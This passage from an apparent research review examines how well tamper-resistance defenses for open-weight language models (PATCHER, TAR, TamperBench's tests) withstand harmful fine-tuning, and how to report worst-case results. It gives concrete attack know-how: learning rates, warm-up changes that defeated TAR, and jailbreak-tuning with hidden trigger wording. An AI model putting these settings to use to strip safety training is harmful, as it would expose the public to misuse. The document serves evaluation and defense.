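At the default settings PATCHER scored 30 points below the baseline, while in the other nine rows the difference was between 3 and 16 points. This is probably because the default attack closely resembles the attacks PATCHER trained against, which also used AdamW, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 4. PATCHER's developers acknowledge that it remains vulnerable at certain learning rates and with certain optimizers, and suggest simulating attacks with a wider variety of both. TAR already trains against several learning rates, but its scores here were worse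 than the baseline's in every row, so this comparison can't show whether variety helps.

Comparisons with the default row need some caution. The change in the last row seems to be a warm-up of only 20 steps out of 2,000, yet the baseline scores 12 points lower than in the default row. Either the first few steps matter a great deal or the runs differed in some other way.

The success of the team's LoRA attacks also depended on the learning rate. At rank 32 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the attack succeeded on only 1.3 percent of questions for the baseline, so PATCHER's 0.7 percent is little evidence that it resists the attack. Raising the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁵ increased the success rates to 67.5 percent for the baseline and 61.0 percent for PATCHER. At the higher learning rate and rank 128, they were 73.9 and 63.3 percent.

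### How much the PATCHER results establish

The team changed one setting at a time and did not search for the strongest attack. Four learning rates, three batch sizes, three optimizers and three schedules make 108 combinations, of which the table covers ten. It omits, for example, RMSProp at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which combines two changes that each weakened PATCHER. The team also didn't test SGD or AdaFactor. The highest learning rate tested was 10⁻⁴, where the score was already lower than at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

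The sweep covers only the 1.5-billion-parameter model. PATCHER gave less protection to the largest model tested, Llama3-8B, on which even the default attack succeeded 46.0 percent of the time, versus 76.8 percent for the baseline. Protection was also weaker when the harmful examples came from the Toxic-DPO dataset, where the success rate on one set of questions was 71.4 percent with PATCHER and 76.1 percent without it. In two of four attacks that began with a different training loss, the PATCHER model ended up slightly or clearly more harmful than the baseline.

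The size of PATCHER's advantage also depends on the judge. When four other models re-rated the answers from the default attack, the baseline's average score was between 13.5 and 21.6 percent, and PATCHER's was between 10.2 and 16.9 percent. PATCHER still had the lowest score with every judge, but its lead over the baseline was only 3 to 6 points, about as large as the variation between its own runs. Its lead over Booster and Vaccine was much larger, but those two were weak comparisons in this test because they did worse than ordinary safety training with all four judges.

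To check Qwen3-Max, the original judge, a student labeled 650 answers by hand. The student agreed with 74 to 81 percent of Qwen3-Max's flags, depending on the set of questions. This suggests its ratings are reasonable overall. The check doesn't explain why the other judges lowered the baseline's score so much more than PATCHER's, because the team does not say which models produced the labeled answers.

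It is hard to judge how PATCHER affects ordinary users. After an attack that mixed harmful examples with Alpaca data, the PATCHER model scored 41.9 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 35.7 percent for the baseline. So the defense did not stop the model from learning or keeping useful abilities. However, the team's utility results all come from fine-tuned models, not the defended model as a user would first download it. The results also do not cover how often the defended model refuses harmless questions, which is a concern because it trained for 15,000 steps on safe answers to harmful requests. The sweep over settings has no utility scores either, so the success rate at 10⁻⁴ could be lower because the attack had begun to damage the model.

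The PATCHER model learned less mathematics with LoRA at the default learning rate than with full-parameter tuning. Its GSM8K accuracy after fine-tuning was 16.6 percent at rank 32 and 20.0 percent at rank 128, compared with 29.6 percent after full-parameter tuning. The low learning rate is a more likely cause than PATCHER, because the baseline reached only 16.0 percent at both ranks.

All of these results come from the team that built PATCHER. In one side experiment, the team used each attack vector for 200 updates instead of 1,000, and the average success rate of the default attack fell from 20.9 to 13.1 percent. The main tests therefore did not use the strongest version available. The code is public, so an outside evaluator could build the stronger version and search for attacks that break it.

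### Other optimizers on an undefended model

Hossain and colleagues did search over optimizers, in an appendix to TamperBench. They attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without any added defense, using LoRA and an automated search that picks each new configuration in light of earlier results. They ran three searches of 70 trials each:

| Search | Harmful examples | Optimizers allowed | Best StrongREJECT score |
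|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 64 | AdamW | about 0.63 |
| More optimizers | 64 | AdamW, SGD, AdaFactor | similar |
| More data | 3,000 | AdamW | about 0.7 |

Adding SGD and AdaFactor to the search did not produce a stronger attack, and the best trials still used AdamW. More harmful data did strengthen the attack, although it may also have reduced the model's general ability. Hossain and colleagues conclude that AdamW is a reasonable default and use it for all the fine-tuning attacks in their main benchmark.

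This is fair evidence that an attacker gains little from SGD or AdaFactor on an ordinary model, but weaker evidence that these optimizers can't work. An automated search soon concentrates on whatever succeeds early, so it may have run few trials with SGD. SGD also needs much higher learning rates than AdamW. If the search used the same range as the main benchmark, up to 10⁻³, a weight with a gradient of 0.001 would move by at most 10⁻⁶ per step under SGD.

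The result also may not hold for defended models. RMSProp made little difference to the PATCHER team's baseline but a large difference to PATCHER itself, so an optimizer that makes little difference on an undefended model may still get around a defense. Qi and colleagues' attack on RepNoise also suggests this, since the standard trainer that defeated it used a different optimizer from the original code, although the loss masking changed too. To test whether the result holds for a defended model, an evaluator would have to repeat the search on one, with a separate range of learning rates for each optimizer.

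### Batch size

There is little evidence on batch size. In the PATCHER tests, larger batches lowered the attack's success rate against the baseline from 51.1 percent at a batch size of 4 to 37.4 at 8 and 31.9 at 16. This fits the 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. Against PATCHER, the attack's success rate rose from 20.9 percent to 31.3 and then fell to 19.7. The runs were not repeated with different seeds, so the peak at 8 could be due to chance.

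The cause is also unclear, because PATCHER does not report whether the number of steps or epochs was held constant. With 1,000 examples and a batch size of 16, 2,000 steps would make 32 passes through the data, while eight passes would take 500 steps. The learning rate stayed at 10⁻⁵ in either case, so the larger batches may have made the attack weaker. A controlled test would compare batch sizes at an equal number of steps and again at an equal number of examples, with the best learning rate chosen each time. TamperBench doesn't settle the question, because its main search fixes the batch size at 16.

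Feng and colleagues varied batch size in reinforcement-learning attacks on their own defense, TokenBuncher. Such attacks depend on the model giving varied answers, some of which earn a higher reward than others. TokenBuncher trains the model to answer harmful questions with very little variation, which leaves the attacker with almost nothing to reward. It also adds small random changes to the probabilities of unlikely tokens, so that raising those probabilities makes the text incoherent.

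The standard attack used 32 questions per batch and four answers per question. Feng and colleagues also tried 16 questions with eight answers each and eight questions with 16 answers each, keeping the total at 128 answers per batch. On two sets of questions, a moderation model flagged at most 1.6 percent of the defended Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model's answers after either variant, compared with 45 and 79 percent of the undefended model's answers after the standard attack. More answers per question should give the attacker a better estimate of which answers to reinforce, but fewer questions make each update depend more on which questions are drawn. The test shows that this trade-off did not help an attacker with a fixed amount of memory, but it can't isolate the effect of batch size because the number of answers per question changed too.

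## TamperBench: a search over attack settings for every model

TamperBench varies several attack settings together and runs a separate search for each model and attack, whereas the PATCHER team changed one setting at a time on one small model. Hossain and colleagues, mostly from the University of Waterloo and the non-profit research group FAR.AI, published TamperBench in February 2026 and extended it for KDD 2026, a data-mining conference.

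### How the search works

TamperBench covers nine attacks, eight of which fine-tune the model. For each pair of a model and a fine-tuning attack, the procedure is:

1. Optuna, a program that tunes settings automatically, picks an attack configuration.
2. The attack trains a fresh copy of the model with that configuration.
3. StrongREJECT scores the attacked model's harmfulness, and MMLU-Pro scores its general ability.
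4. Optuna uses the harmfulness score to pick the next configuration, and so on for 40 trials.
5. The evaluator discards every trial that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by more than 10 percent and reports the most harmful of the rest.

In symbols, the result for one model and one attack is

max H(m, c), over the trials with U(m, c) ≥ 0.9 · U(m)

where U(m) is the model's MMLU-Pro score before the attack and U(m, c) is its score afterwards. The model's worst-case result is the highest of these values over all the attacks.

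The search covers these ranges:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | anything from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ |
| Maximum number of steps | 16, 64, 128, 256 or 512 |
| Schedule | constant or cosine |
| Chat template | three formats |
| LoRA rank (LoRA attacks only) | 8, 16, 32 or 64 |

A chat template is the fixed text that marks where a request ends and the answer begins. Hossain and colleagues included it because earlier work found that it can change how well an attack succeeds. A few attacks limit training by epochs instead of steps, including the three that hide a little harmful data among harmless text, which run for one to three epochs.

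A grid search tries every combination of values chosen in advance. Optuna's Bayesian search instead uses the results so far to predict which untried settings are likely to do well. For a LoRA attack, a grid with seven learning rates would need 7 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 840 runs. The Bayesian search needs 40, but 40 runs can test at most a third of the 120 combinations of the other four settings, and the search may miss a narrow range in which an attack works.

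An attacker could run the same search, since 40 trials of a fine-tuning attack take roughly three hours on an Nvidia A100 processor, or four to five minutes each. Hossain and colleagues did not tune the ninth attack, which optimizes a set of artificial input vectors and leaves the weights unchanged, because a single run takes about three hours.

### Worst-case results for 21 models

All 21 models failed, each with a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74 even with the limit on lost accuracy. The strongest attack was usually *jailbreak-tuning*, in which the harmful training examples share some added wording and the model learns to comply when that wording appears. About 100 of the 5,000 examples, or 2 percent, are harmful. The attack was designed to get past the data checks of a fine-tuning service, but it also tends to do more damage to open-weight models than training on openly harmful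 data.

The StrongREJECT score combines three judgments about each answer:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing − 2) / 8

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two are ratings from 1 to 5. A low average can therefore mean that the model refuses often or that its harmful answers are vague. In an earlier version of the paper, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.69 across the malicious attacks and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.83. They refused about equally often, in 15 and 12 percent of cases, so the smaller model scored lower mainly because it wrote worse answers, not because it was better protected.

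TamperBench includes five models with added defenses, all versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their scores can be hard to interpret, and the TAR model is the clearest example. Its worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the original model's, but its MMLU-Pro score was only about 0.18 before any attack. The original model scored 0.44 on MMLU-Pro in the earlier version of the paper, and guessing would score about 0.1 because the questions have up to ten options.

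Some of this loss comes from how the answers were formatted. In the earlier version, the TAR model scored 0.16, and 22 percent of its responses did not give the requested answer letter. When Hossain and colleagues had another model grade the content instead, the score rose to 0.24, still well below the 0.40 or more that the other defended models reached. TAR's developers had reported a smaller loss on the easier MMLU test, from 67.3 to 54.7 percent.

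TAR probably preserved some refusals. In the earlier version, the attacked TAR model refused 32 percent of harmful requests on average, compared with 15 percent for the attacked original model, so TAR's lower score did not come only from poorer answers.

The size of TAR's benefit also depends on how TamperBench is set up. TAR reduced the worst case by 0.21 in the earlier version and by 0.12 in the later one. Between the versions, Hossain and colleagues increased the data in their openly harmful attacks from 64 examples to 1,350 and made other changes, so the cause of the difference is unclear. The choice of judge also affects TAR's result, and it can change comparisons between ordinary models. In the earlier version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.77 across the malicious attacks with either of two judges, while Qwen3-8B averaged 0.74 with one and 0.57 with the other. Qwen3-8B therefore looks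 almost as vulnerable as Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the first judge and much safer with the second.

In their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Hossain and colleagues describe another defense, Triplet, as often the most robust. Triplet pulls the model's internal representations of different harmful requests close together, so that the model cannot easily write a detailed answer to any one of them. According to the earlier version of the paper, Triplet lowered the average score across the malicious attacks by 0.25 but the worst-case score by only 0.01. It would therefore hinder an attacker who tried one attack at random much more than one who tried them all.

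### What the utility constraint changes

Without the limit on lost accuracy, the search often selects attacks that ruin the model. One such attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59 percent to 18, while the limit requires at least 53. In the earlier version, a model with a defense called ReFAT fell from 40 percent to zero when the search had no such limit. A damaged model can still get a high StrongREJECT score, because the judge rates how specific and convincing an answer is and does not check whether its instructions would work.

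The constraint also affects which models appear robust. When Hossain and colleagues raised the permitted accuracy loss from 10 to 20 percent, harmfulness rose by 0.10 or more for Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and the Triplet model. These models had appeared resistant partly because of the assumption that an attacker would reject a model that lost more than 10 percent of its accuracy. An attacker might accept a larger loss for some purposes.

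A 10 percent limit is also hard to enforce with a short test. Hossain and colleagues used 140 of the MMLU-Pro questions to save computation. For a model that answers 59 percent correctly, the standard error of the score is

√(0.59 × 0.41 / 140) ≈ 0.042

or about four percentage points, and the permitted fall is six points. Chance can therefore push an acceptable attack over the limit or let a damaging one through.

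The problem is worse for TAR. A score of 0.18 means about 25 correct answers, so the constraint excludes any attack after which the model answers three fewer questions correctly. The search may have discarded attacks that removed TAR's protection without doing much further damage, which would make TAR look more robust than it is. But undoing a defense can also restore accuracy, as it did when Zloczower and colleagues attacked Vaccine, and the constraint would not exclude such an attack.

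Optuna receives only the harmfulness score, and the evaluator applies the accuracy limit after the search ends. If the most harmful configurations also break the accuracy limit, Optuna will keep choosing similar ones, and few of the 40 trials may count. An attacker who gave Optuna both scores could focus the search on usable models and might find a more harmful one. The published scores may therefore understate how harmful a usable model an attacker can produce in 40 trials.

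MMLU-Pro also doesn't cover every ability an attacker may need. Hossain and colleagues compared several tests on 16 attacked versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Base. Changes in MMLU-Pro scores closely followed changes in programming and instruction-following scores, but were only weakly related to changes in mathematics scores. An attack could therefore meet the MMLU-Pro constraint and still destroy much of the model's mathematical ability.

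### Seven re-implemented defenses

Hossain and colleagues tested the five defended models using weights released by the defenses' developers. This rules out mistakes in reimplementing the defenses but restricts the comparison to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so they also wrote or adapted code for seven defenses that can be applied to other models (Booster, CRL, CTRL, RSN-Tune, SDD, T-Vaccine and TAR). Most of the seven failed under the tuned attacks.

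A faulty reimplementation could fail even if the original defense worked, so Hossain and colleagues checked their code in smaller experiments. In these checks, Booster and CTRL gave some protection against a single LoRA attack. The table gives the results of the other five checks.

| Defense | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CRL, a new implementation of Triplet | automatically generated jailbreak prompts, without fine-tuning | attack success fell from 15 to 5 percent |
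| RSN-Tune, which retrains the neurons most important for safety | harmless fine-tuning | no clear benefit, with this code or the original |
| SDD | fine-tuning on 10, 50 and 100 examples | resisted the attack with 10 examples; the model lost general ability with 50 and 100 |
| T-Vaccine, a version of Vaccine that perturbs only selected layers | fine-tuning with 10 percent harmful data | 7 percent harmful answers, compared with 15 percent in the original paper |
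| TAR | five attacks taken from the TAR paper | average StrongREJECT score of 0.717, compared with 0.760 without the defense |

These checks make simple copying errors less likely, except with RSN-Tune, where neither version of the code had a measurable effect. They also show that some of the defenses were unlikely to succeed in the main test. CRL's developers designed it to stop adversarial prompts and attacks on the model's internal representations, and RSN-Tune's developers designed it for harmless fine-tuning, so failure against harmful fine-tuning would not contradict the original claims for either. TAR's developers did design it to resist harmful fine-tuning, but the copy lowered the score by only 0.043 even against attacks from the TAR paper.

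Two of the copies worked only after Hossain and colleagues changed the published settings. SDD had little effect at its original learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so they raised it 40-fold, to 2 × 10⁻⁵. CTRL's original 50 epochs made the model forget much of what it had learned, so they used five. A defense's published settings, like an attack's, may suit only the model and code its developers used to test it.

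### Tuning the defense as well as the attack

If an evaluator tunes the attack for every model but leaves the defense at its published settings, the test favors the attacker. If the defense then fails, its basic idea may be wrong, or its learning rate may just not suit the new model. The RepNoise paper had the opposite imbalance because it tuned the defense far more than the attack. To judge the idea behind a defense, an evaluator has to search a reasonable range of settings for both the attack and the defense.

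The two searches are not symmetrical, because the developer must choose first and the attacker can then study the released weights. If m_d is the model defended with settings d, the developer wants the settings that achieve

min over d of [ max over c of H(m_d, c) ]

The evaluator has to repeat the inner search for the best attack for every candidate version of a defense. With 30 candidates and 40 attack trials each, testing one defense on one model requires 1,200 attacks. At four and a half minutes per attack, they would take about 90 hours on one A100, plus the time to train the 30 defended models.

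Hossain and colleagues ran a version that used less compute on three models. They used 40 trials to tune the attack on the undefended model and 30 trials to tune the defense. Each defense trial produced a defended model, and they searched for the settings that left it least harmful after an attack.

In this test, new settings for Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a weakened LoRA attack, but every configuration on all three models stayed at 0.82 or above under the strong one. Someone who reported only the weakened attack could have claimed that Booster removed seven eighths of the harm.

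The weakened attack is still a meaningful test for some purposes, because it clearly worked on the undefended model and resembles the case of a customer whose dataset contains a few harmful examples. Booster may be useful in that case if the provider also limits the number of steps. For published weights, the strong attack is the relevant test, and poor settings no longer convincingly explain Booster's failure there. Thirty trials can't rule out better settings, but such settings would have to differ greatly in effect from any that the search found.

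The results also show why developers may want to tune defenses against weak attacks. When every configuration scores above 0.82, the differences between them are small and provide little guidance for a search. The weakened attack gives a much clearer signal, but tuning against it can produce a defense that stops only weak attacks. Developers might do better to start with a weak attack, then increase the number of steps and the share of harmful data in stages.

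A search over defense settings needs its own check on general ability. TamperBench's tool for tuning defenses minimizes the StrongREJECT score after the attack, so without one it could select a defense that leaves the model unable to answer anything. TAR's low MMLU-Pro score shows that a defense can damage general ability.

Hossain and colleagues also tuned TAR-V, a simplified version of TAR from the T-Vaccine team's code. TAR-V simulates an attack of one SGD step, while the original TAR simulates 64 steps with AdamW. This difference is large enough that results for TAR-V are weak evidence about the original.

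### What the search leaves out

The search table in the KDD version fixes the batch size at 16, while the earlier version varied it from 8 to 64 for LoRA and from 4 to 16 for full-parameter tuning. The KDD table also fixes the optimizer, and the separate search over optimizers covered only an undefended model.

The table also omits warm-up for the attacker, although a longer warm-up was one of the changes Qi and colleagues used to defeat TAR. TamperBench's software supports warm-up, and the paper counts it among the settings that matter for effective attacks, but Hossain and colleagues searched over it only when training the TAR-V defense. The table doesn't include the random seed either, so the search does not deliberately repeat a promising configuration with different seeds.

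The openly harmful attacks stop at 512 steps. With a batch size of 16, that is 8,192 examples, or about six passes through the 1,350 in the dataset. Zloczower and colleagues ran 3,375 steps, and O'Brien and colleagues ran up to 10,000. A defense that only delays an attack could therefore look better in TamperBench than it would against an attacker who trains for longer.

Adding more settings or trials to the existing search could raise a model's worst-case score but never lower it, so the finding that all 21 models are vulnerable holds despite the gaps in the search. The evidence for differences between models is weaker. TAR's advantage of 0.12 is especially doubtful because the search omits warm-up, which is known to help attacks against TAR.

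The choice of models also limits the results. Five of the 21 are experimental versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, although University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026), which announced the work, describes the 21 as among the "most popular" open-weight language models. Most have at most 8 billion weights, fewer than half as many as GPT-OSS-20B, which Rosati and colleagues attacked. Hossain and colleagues also tested only defenses that preserve refusals, so their results do not apply to O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which are meant to lack the dangerous knowledge.

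## Reporting the worst result instead of the default or the average

A sweep can produce hundreds of harmfulness scores for one model, but a results table usually has room for only one or two. Which scores the table includes can change whether a defense appears to work, even when nobody disputes the runs.

### Five summaries of the same runs

As before, H is harmfulness and U is general ability. U(m) is measured before the attack, and H(m, c, s) and U(m, c, s) are measured after an attack with configuration c and seed s.

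| Summary | Definition | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Default result | H(m, c₀, s₀) for one chosen configuration and seed | How harmful is the model after this particular attack? |
| Mean | average of H(m, c, s) over all runs | How harmful is it on average if someone picks one of these attacks at random? |
| Maximum | highest H(m, c, s) over all runs | What is the highest score the evaluator could produce? |
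| Constrained maximum | highest H(m, c, s) among runs with U(m, c, s) ≥ (1 − δ) · U(m) | How harmful is the worst model that still works? |
| Expected best of k | average of the highest H over k randomly chosen runs | How harmful a model can an attacker expect after k attempts? |

TamperBench reports the constrained maximum, with δ at 0.1.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested TAR when they compared BECON with RepNoise, so most of these summaries can be calculated for three defenses. The table below uses their attacks at six learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, each run for five epochs with one seed. Scores are percentages of harmful answers, and the default is the attack at 10⁻⁵. The constrained maximum can't be calculated because they report only harmfulness for these attacks.

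| Summary | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default result | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 48.7 | 32.6 | 32.3 |
| Expected best of 2 | 53.6 | 43.9 | 44.6 |
| Expected best of 5 | 55.8 | 53.9 | 53.2 |
| Maximum | 56.1 | 56.1 | 54.8 |

The maximum scores for the three defenses are within 1.3 points of each other, and an attacker who tries five learning rates at random can expect nearly the same result against all of them. At the default setting, however, BECON looks more than 40 times as good as TAR.

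The mean depends heavily on which attacks the evaluator includes. Without the two highest learning rates, BECON's mean would fall from 32.3 to 21.1, although the defense would be no stronger. Adding weak attacks to a sweep lowers the mean but can't lower the maximum. TAR's developers reported a mean over 28 attack configurations. Two of these attacks, both using LoRA, broke the defense, but they had only a fourteenth of the weight in the mean.

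A mean is still the right summary for accidental harm, provided the evaluator weights the configurations by how often ordinary users choose them. Hossain and colleagues report a mean beside their worst case to indicate how much searching an attacker might need. But each score in that mean is already the best of 40 trials for one type of attack, so the mean is a poor measure of how many trials the attacker needs. The expected best score from k trials measures this directly.

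### Repeated attempts

Suppose an attack with fixed settings succeeds with probability p each time the attacker runs it with a new seed. The probability of at least one success in k independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a fine-tuning attack succeeds in one run in five, a developer who tests the defense with a single seed has an 80 percent chance of seeing it hold. The probability of at least one success rises to 67 percent with five runs (1 − 0.8⁵) and 99.99 percent with 40.

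Qi and colleagues found a case like this in a version of TAR meant to remove knowledge of biological weapons. If the defense works, the model should score about 25 percent on a multiple-choice test, the same as guessing. TAR's developers had reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third reached about 45 percent. Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five seeds. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, but the strongest run of each attack scored above 60 percent, close to the original model's score.

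The same formula shows that a few failed attacks prove little. If all of five runs fail, the success rate could still be as high as 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If all of forty runs fail, it could still be as high as 7 percent. At either of these rates, an attacker who made as many attempts as the evaluator would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out a rare success, the evaluator therefore needs many more runs than the attacker can make.

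This arithmetic applies to reruns of one configuration with new seeds. If a configuration fails because its learning rate is too low, it will probably fail with every seed, so the evaluator learns more by changing the learning rate. A sensible plan is to try many configurations once and then repeat the most promising ones.

### What Qi and colleagues recommend

Qi and colleagues ask developers to state whether they claim robustness to harmless fine-tuning, to a limited set of modifications or to any adversary. They also recommend that evaluators repeat attacks with different seeds, use several measures of safety and check for side effects on ordinary tasks. For security claims, Qi and colleagues consider the worst case more important than the average.

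They also ask for adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs for the particular defense, as they did for TAR. They plotted the training loss during attacks that TAR sometimes resisted and saw it jump in the first few steps, where the gradients were extremely large. They suspected that these large first updates broke the model, so they lengthened the warm-up from 30 steps to 100 and added a cosine decay, which kept the early updates small. The jump largely disappeared, and the attack succeeded consistently. TamperBench's search would have missed this change because it doesn't vary the warm-up, so an evaluator who understands how a defense works may succeed with one well-chosen run where a large sweep fails.

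Their comparison with safe ratings also helps to decide when an attack refutes a worst-case claim. A single success within the stated limits refutes the claim. An attack that needs twice as many steps as the claim allows does not, just as a burglar who takes half an hour to open a safe does not disprove its 15-minute rating.

### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers had the same problem earlier with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Qi and colleagues point out that after a decade of work, defenses published at leading conferences still regularly fail when someone slightly changes the attack or fixes a detail of the code.

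In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini and colleagues recommend a precise threat model, attacks adapted to the defense, and a worst case calculated separately for each image. In 2020 Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that need no manual tuning. A classifier gets credit for an image only if it labels the image correctly under all four. A standard set makes results from different papers comparable, but developers can also learn to design defenses against those particular attacks.

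Evaluators could adapt the image-by-image worst case to fine-tuning by taking the worst case question by question. An attacker who has run several attacks can keep all the resulting models and ask each one every question. If one model answers half of the harmful questions and another answers the other half, each scores about 0.5, but together they answer all of them. The maximum of H would then understate what the attacker has gained, if the attacker can recognize the better answer.

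### Standards for developers

Developers still rarely run adversarial fine-tuning tests before releasing a model. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing so. They add that the field has no standard procedure for these tests.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, and Z.AI, a company that releases open-weight models, produced the framework together. They ask developers to repeat the affected tests when the training data, architecture or release method changes materially. They also ask developers to show the uncertainty in their risk estimates, because earlier evaluations have made safeguards look more durable than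 they were.

The framework distinguishes four kinds of user:

- ordinary users, who do not change the weights
- skilled developers with a single machine and public tools such as LoRA
- professional teams that can carry out full fine-tuning
- well-resourced actors with money, data and expertise comparable to the developer's

An evaluator could turn the last three into attack budgets and report the worst case for each. The framework also gives a good reason not to average over them. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download and run, so the harm the least capable users can do depends on the most capable attacker willing to share a model.

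Tse and colleagues do not specify how many seeds, configurations or runs to use. They also say simulated tampering gives an upper bound on a model's worst behavior, but the highest score found in a sweep is only a lower bound, because a better search could find a higher one. They note that the EU AI Act's Code of Practice requires evaluations and adversarial testing for openly licensed models with systemic risk, but their summary of it gives no rule for reporting the results.

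### How the maximum grows with the search

An evaluator who tries more configurations is likely to find a worse result. If one defense gets 40 trials and another gets 400, the second may look worse only because it had more trials. Defenses need equal search budgets for a fair comparison, and the budget should be reported beside the score.

A better solution is to report how the best result changes with the budget. Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, devised a way to do this for ordinary machine-learning experiments without any extra training. If an evaluator has scores from N randomly chosen configurations, the expected best of n is approximately

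Σ v · [F(v)ⁿ − F₋(v)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over the different scores v, F(v) is the share of scores at or below v, and F₋(v) is the share strictly below v. The term in brackets is the probability that v is the highest of n scores drawn at random. The expected best values for TAR, RepNoise and BECON above come from this formula.

In one experiment, Card and colleagues compared a simple text classifier with a neural network over 50 trials each. The simple classifier had the better expected result with fewer than ten trials, and the neural network was better after that. Reporting only the best of the 50 trials would have hidden this. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains agents to reach goals using recorded data, reports results in a similar way. Its expected success rate is 65 percent after one evaluation, 80 percent after 35 and 84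 percent after 200, so most of the gain from searching comes in the first 35 evaluations.

The formula assumes that the evaluator chose the configurations independently and at random. Optuna, the program TamperBench uses, picks each configuration based on earlier results, so the formula doesn't apply to its results. An evaluator could repeat the Optuna search several times and average the best score reached after each number of trials, or use a random search for this part of the report. Neither method shows what would happen with a larger budget than the one tested.

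### Why the winner needs a second test

The highest of many harmfulness scores tends to be too high, because each score is a noisy average over a limited set of questions. If the scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 0.35, a test with 313 questions has a standard error of about 0.02. If 40 attacked models are all equally harmful, the highest of their scores will on average be about 2.2 standard errors, or 0.04, too high. This selection bias grows with a smaller set of questions or a less consistent judge.

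An evaluator can correct this selection bias by scoring the selected model again on questions not used in the search. The new score may be lower, but selection no longer inflates it. The model selected from the undefended model's runs needs the same second test, or the comparison will favor the defense.

Rerunning the attack with new seeds measures how often it works, which is the p in the formula for repeated attempts. An evaluator should not replace the winning model's score with the average of the reruns, because an attacker who gets a truly harmful model from one lucky seed can keep it even if the next 19 runs fail. A full report therefore gives the winning model's score on new questions and, separately, its configuration's success rate with new seeds.

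### The cost of a sweep

Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive, because even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate, length, algorithm and data. Nobody yet knows in general which configurations a test needs. Requiring a large sweep from everyone could also exclude small research groups.

However, refuting a weak defense takes few runs. If one run in five breaks it, an evaluator who stops at the first confirmed success needs five runs on average. Only a defense that keeps holding requires a long search, and its developers have the most to gain from funding that search. Evaluators can also start with attacks that broke earlier defenses.

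Publishing every trial, including the failures, would reduce the compute needed for later sweeps because other researchers could see which settings rarely matter. Reporting the compute used would show how thorough the search was. Card and colleagues estimated that matching the score in one earlier paper took about 18 days of GPU time, a figure the earlier paper had not reported. They also checked 50 papers chosen at random from a 2018 conference on language processing, and none included everything on their list of recommended details. Journals and conferences may therefore have to require these details rather than just recommend them.

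### Harm against the attacker's compute

Reporting only the worst result can make a useful defense look worthless. If an undefended model fails after 50 steps and a defended one after 5,000, both may get the same worst-case score, even though the defense made the attack take 100 times as many steps. This matters because Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that practical defenses can therefore only make the attack take more effort.

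*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines a measure for this. For an attack protocol A, which fixes the trainable weights, the optimizer and the learning-rate rule, the *hitting time* is

τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε

where θ stands for the released weights, L is the training loss on the attack data, ε is a target chosen in advance, and E is the average over the attack's random choices. If the average loss never reaches the target, the hitting time is infinite. The paper counts training steps only, so a claim about total compute must specify any preparation separately.

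Three changes would make the measure more useful for harmful fine-tuning. First, the target should be a harmfulness score with a limit on lost accuracy, since a low training loss does not guarantee harmful answers to new questions. Second, the evaluator should report the expected compute needed to get one successful run, instead of averaging over seeds. This is the compute for one run divided by p, the probability that a run succeeds. If one run in five succeeds, the average may never reach the target, but an attacker needs only five runs on average. Third, the evaluator should use the successful protocol that needs the least compute, because an attacker is free to choose it.

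The results from Nguyen and colleagues show why the last change matters. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the TAR model gives more than 50 percent harmful answers by the 10-epoch test, BECON by the 50-epoch test and RepNoise by the 75-epoch test. BECON and RepNoise therefore seem to require several times as many epochs of attack as TAR. At 5 × 10⁻⁴, all three pass 50 percent within five epochs. A curve drawn at the lower rate would mostly measure the effect of a poorly chosen learning rate. Each point on the curve should be the constrained maximum for that amount of compute, with the settings retuned for each point.

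Even an accurate curve shows only how much work the first successful attacker has to do. Later attackers can skip the search by copying the published settings, or skip both the search and the training by downloading the attacked model. Delaying attackers therefore helps most when few people want to attack the model or when those who do are unlikely to share what they produce.

### A reporting template

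A compact report needs to state the test's limits and include a short table of results. The example below uses made-up numbers for an imaginary defense called Latch. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1.

| Item to state | Latch |
|---|---|
| Claim | harmfulness stays at or below 0.5 against an attacker with 40 runs of up to 1,000 steps |
| Permitted attacks | full-parameter tuning or LoRA with AdamW, batch size 16, learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, warm-up of up to 100 steps |
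| Utility constraint | the attacked model loses at most 10 percent of its accuracy |
| Search | 40 random configurations at each of three lengths, for Latch and for the undefended model |
| Second tests | the winning model on new questions; the cheapest successful configuration with 20 new seeds |
| Cost of the test | about 45 GPU-hours of training |

A run of 1,000 steps takes 20 minutes on one GPU, and shorter runs take proportionally less. The results are for 1,000 steps unless the row gives another length.

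| Result | Undefended | Latch |
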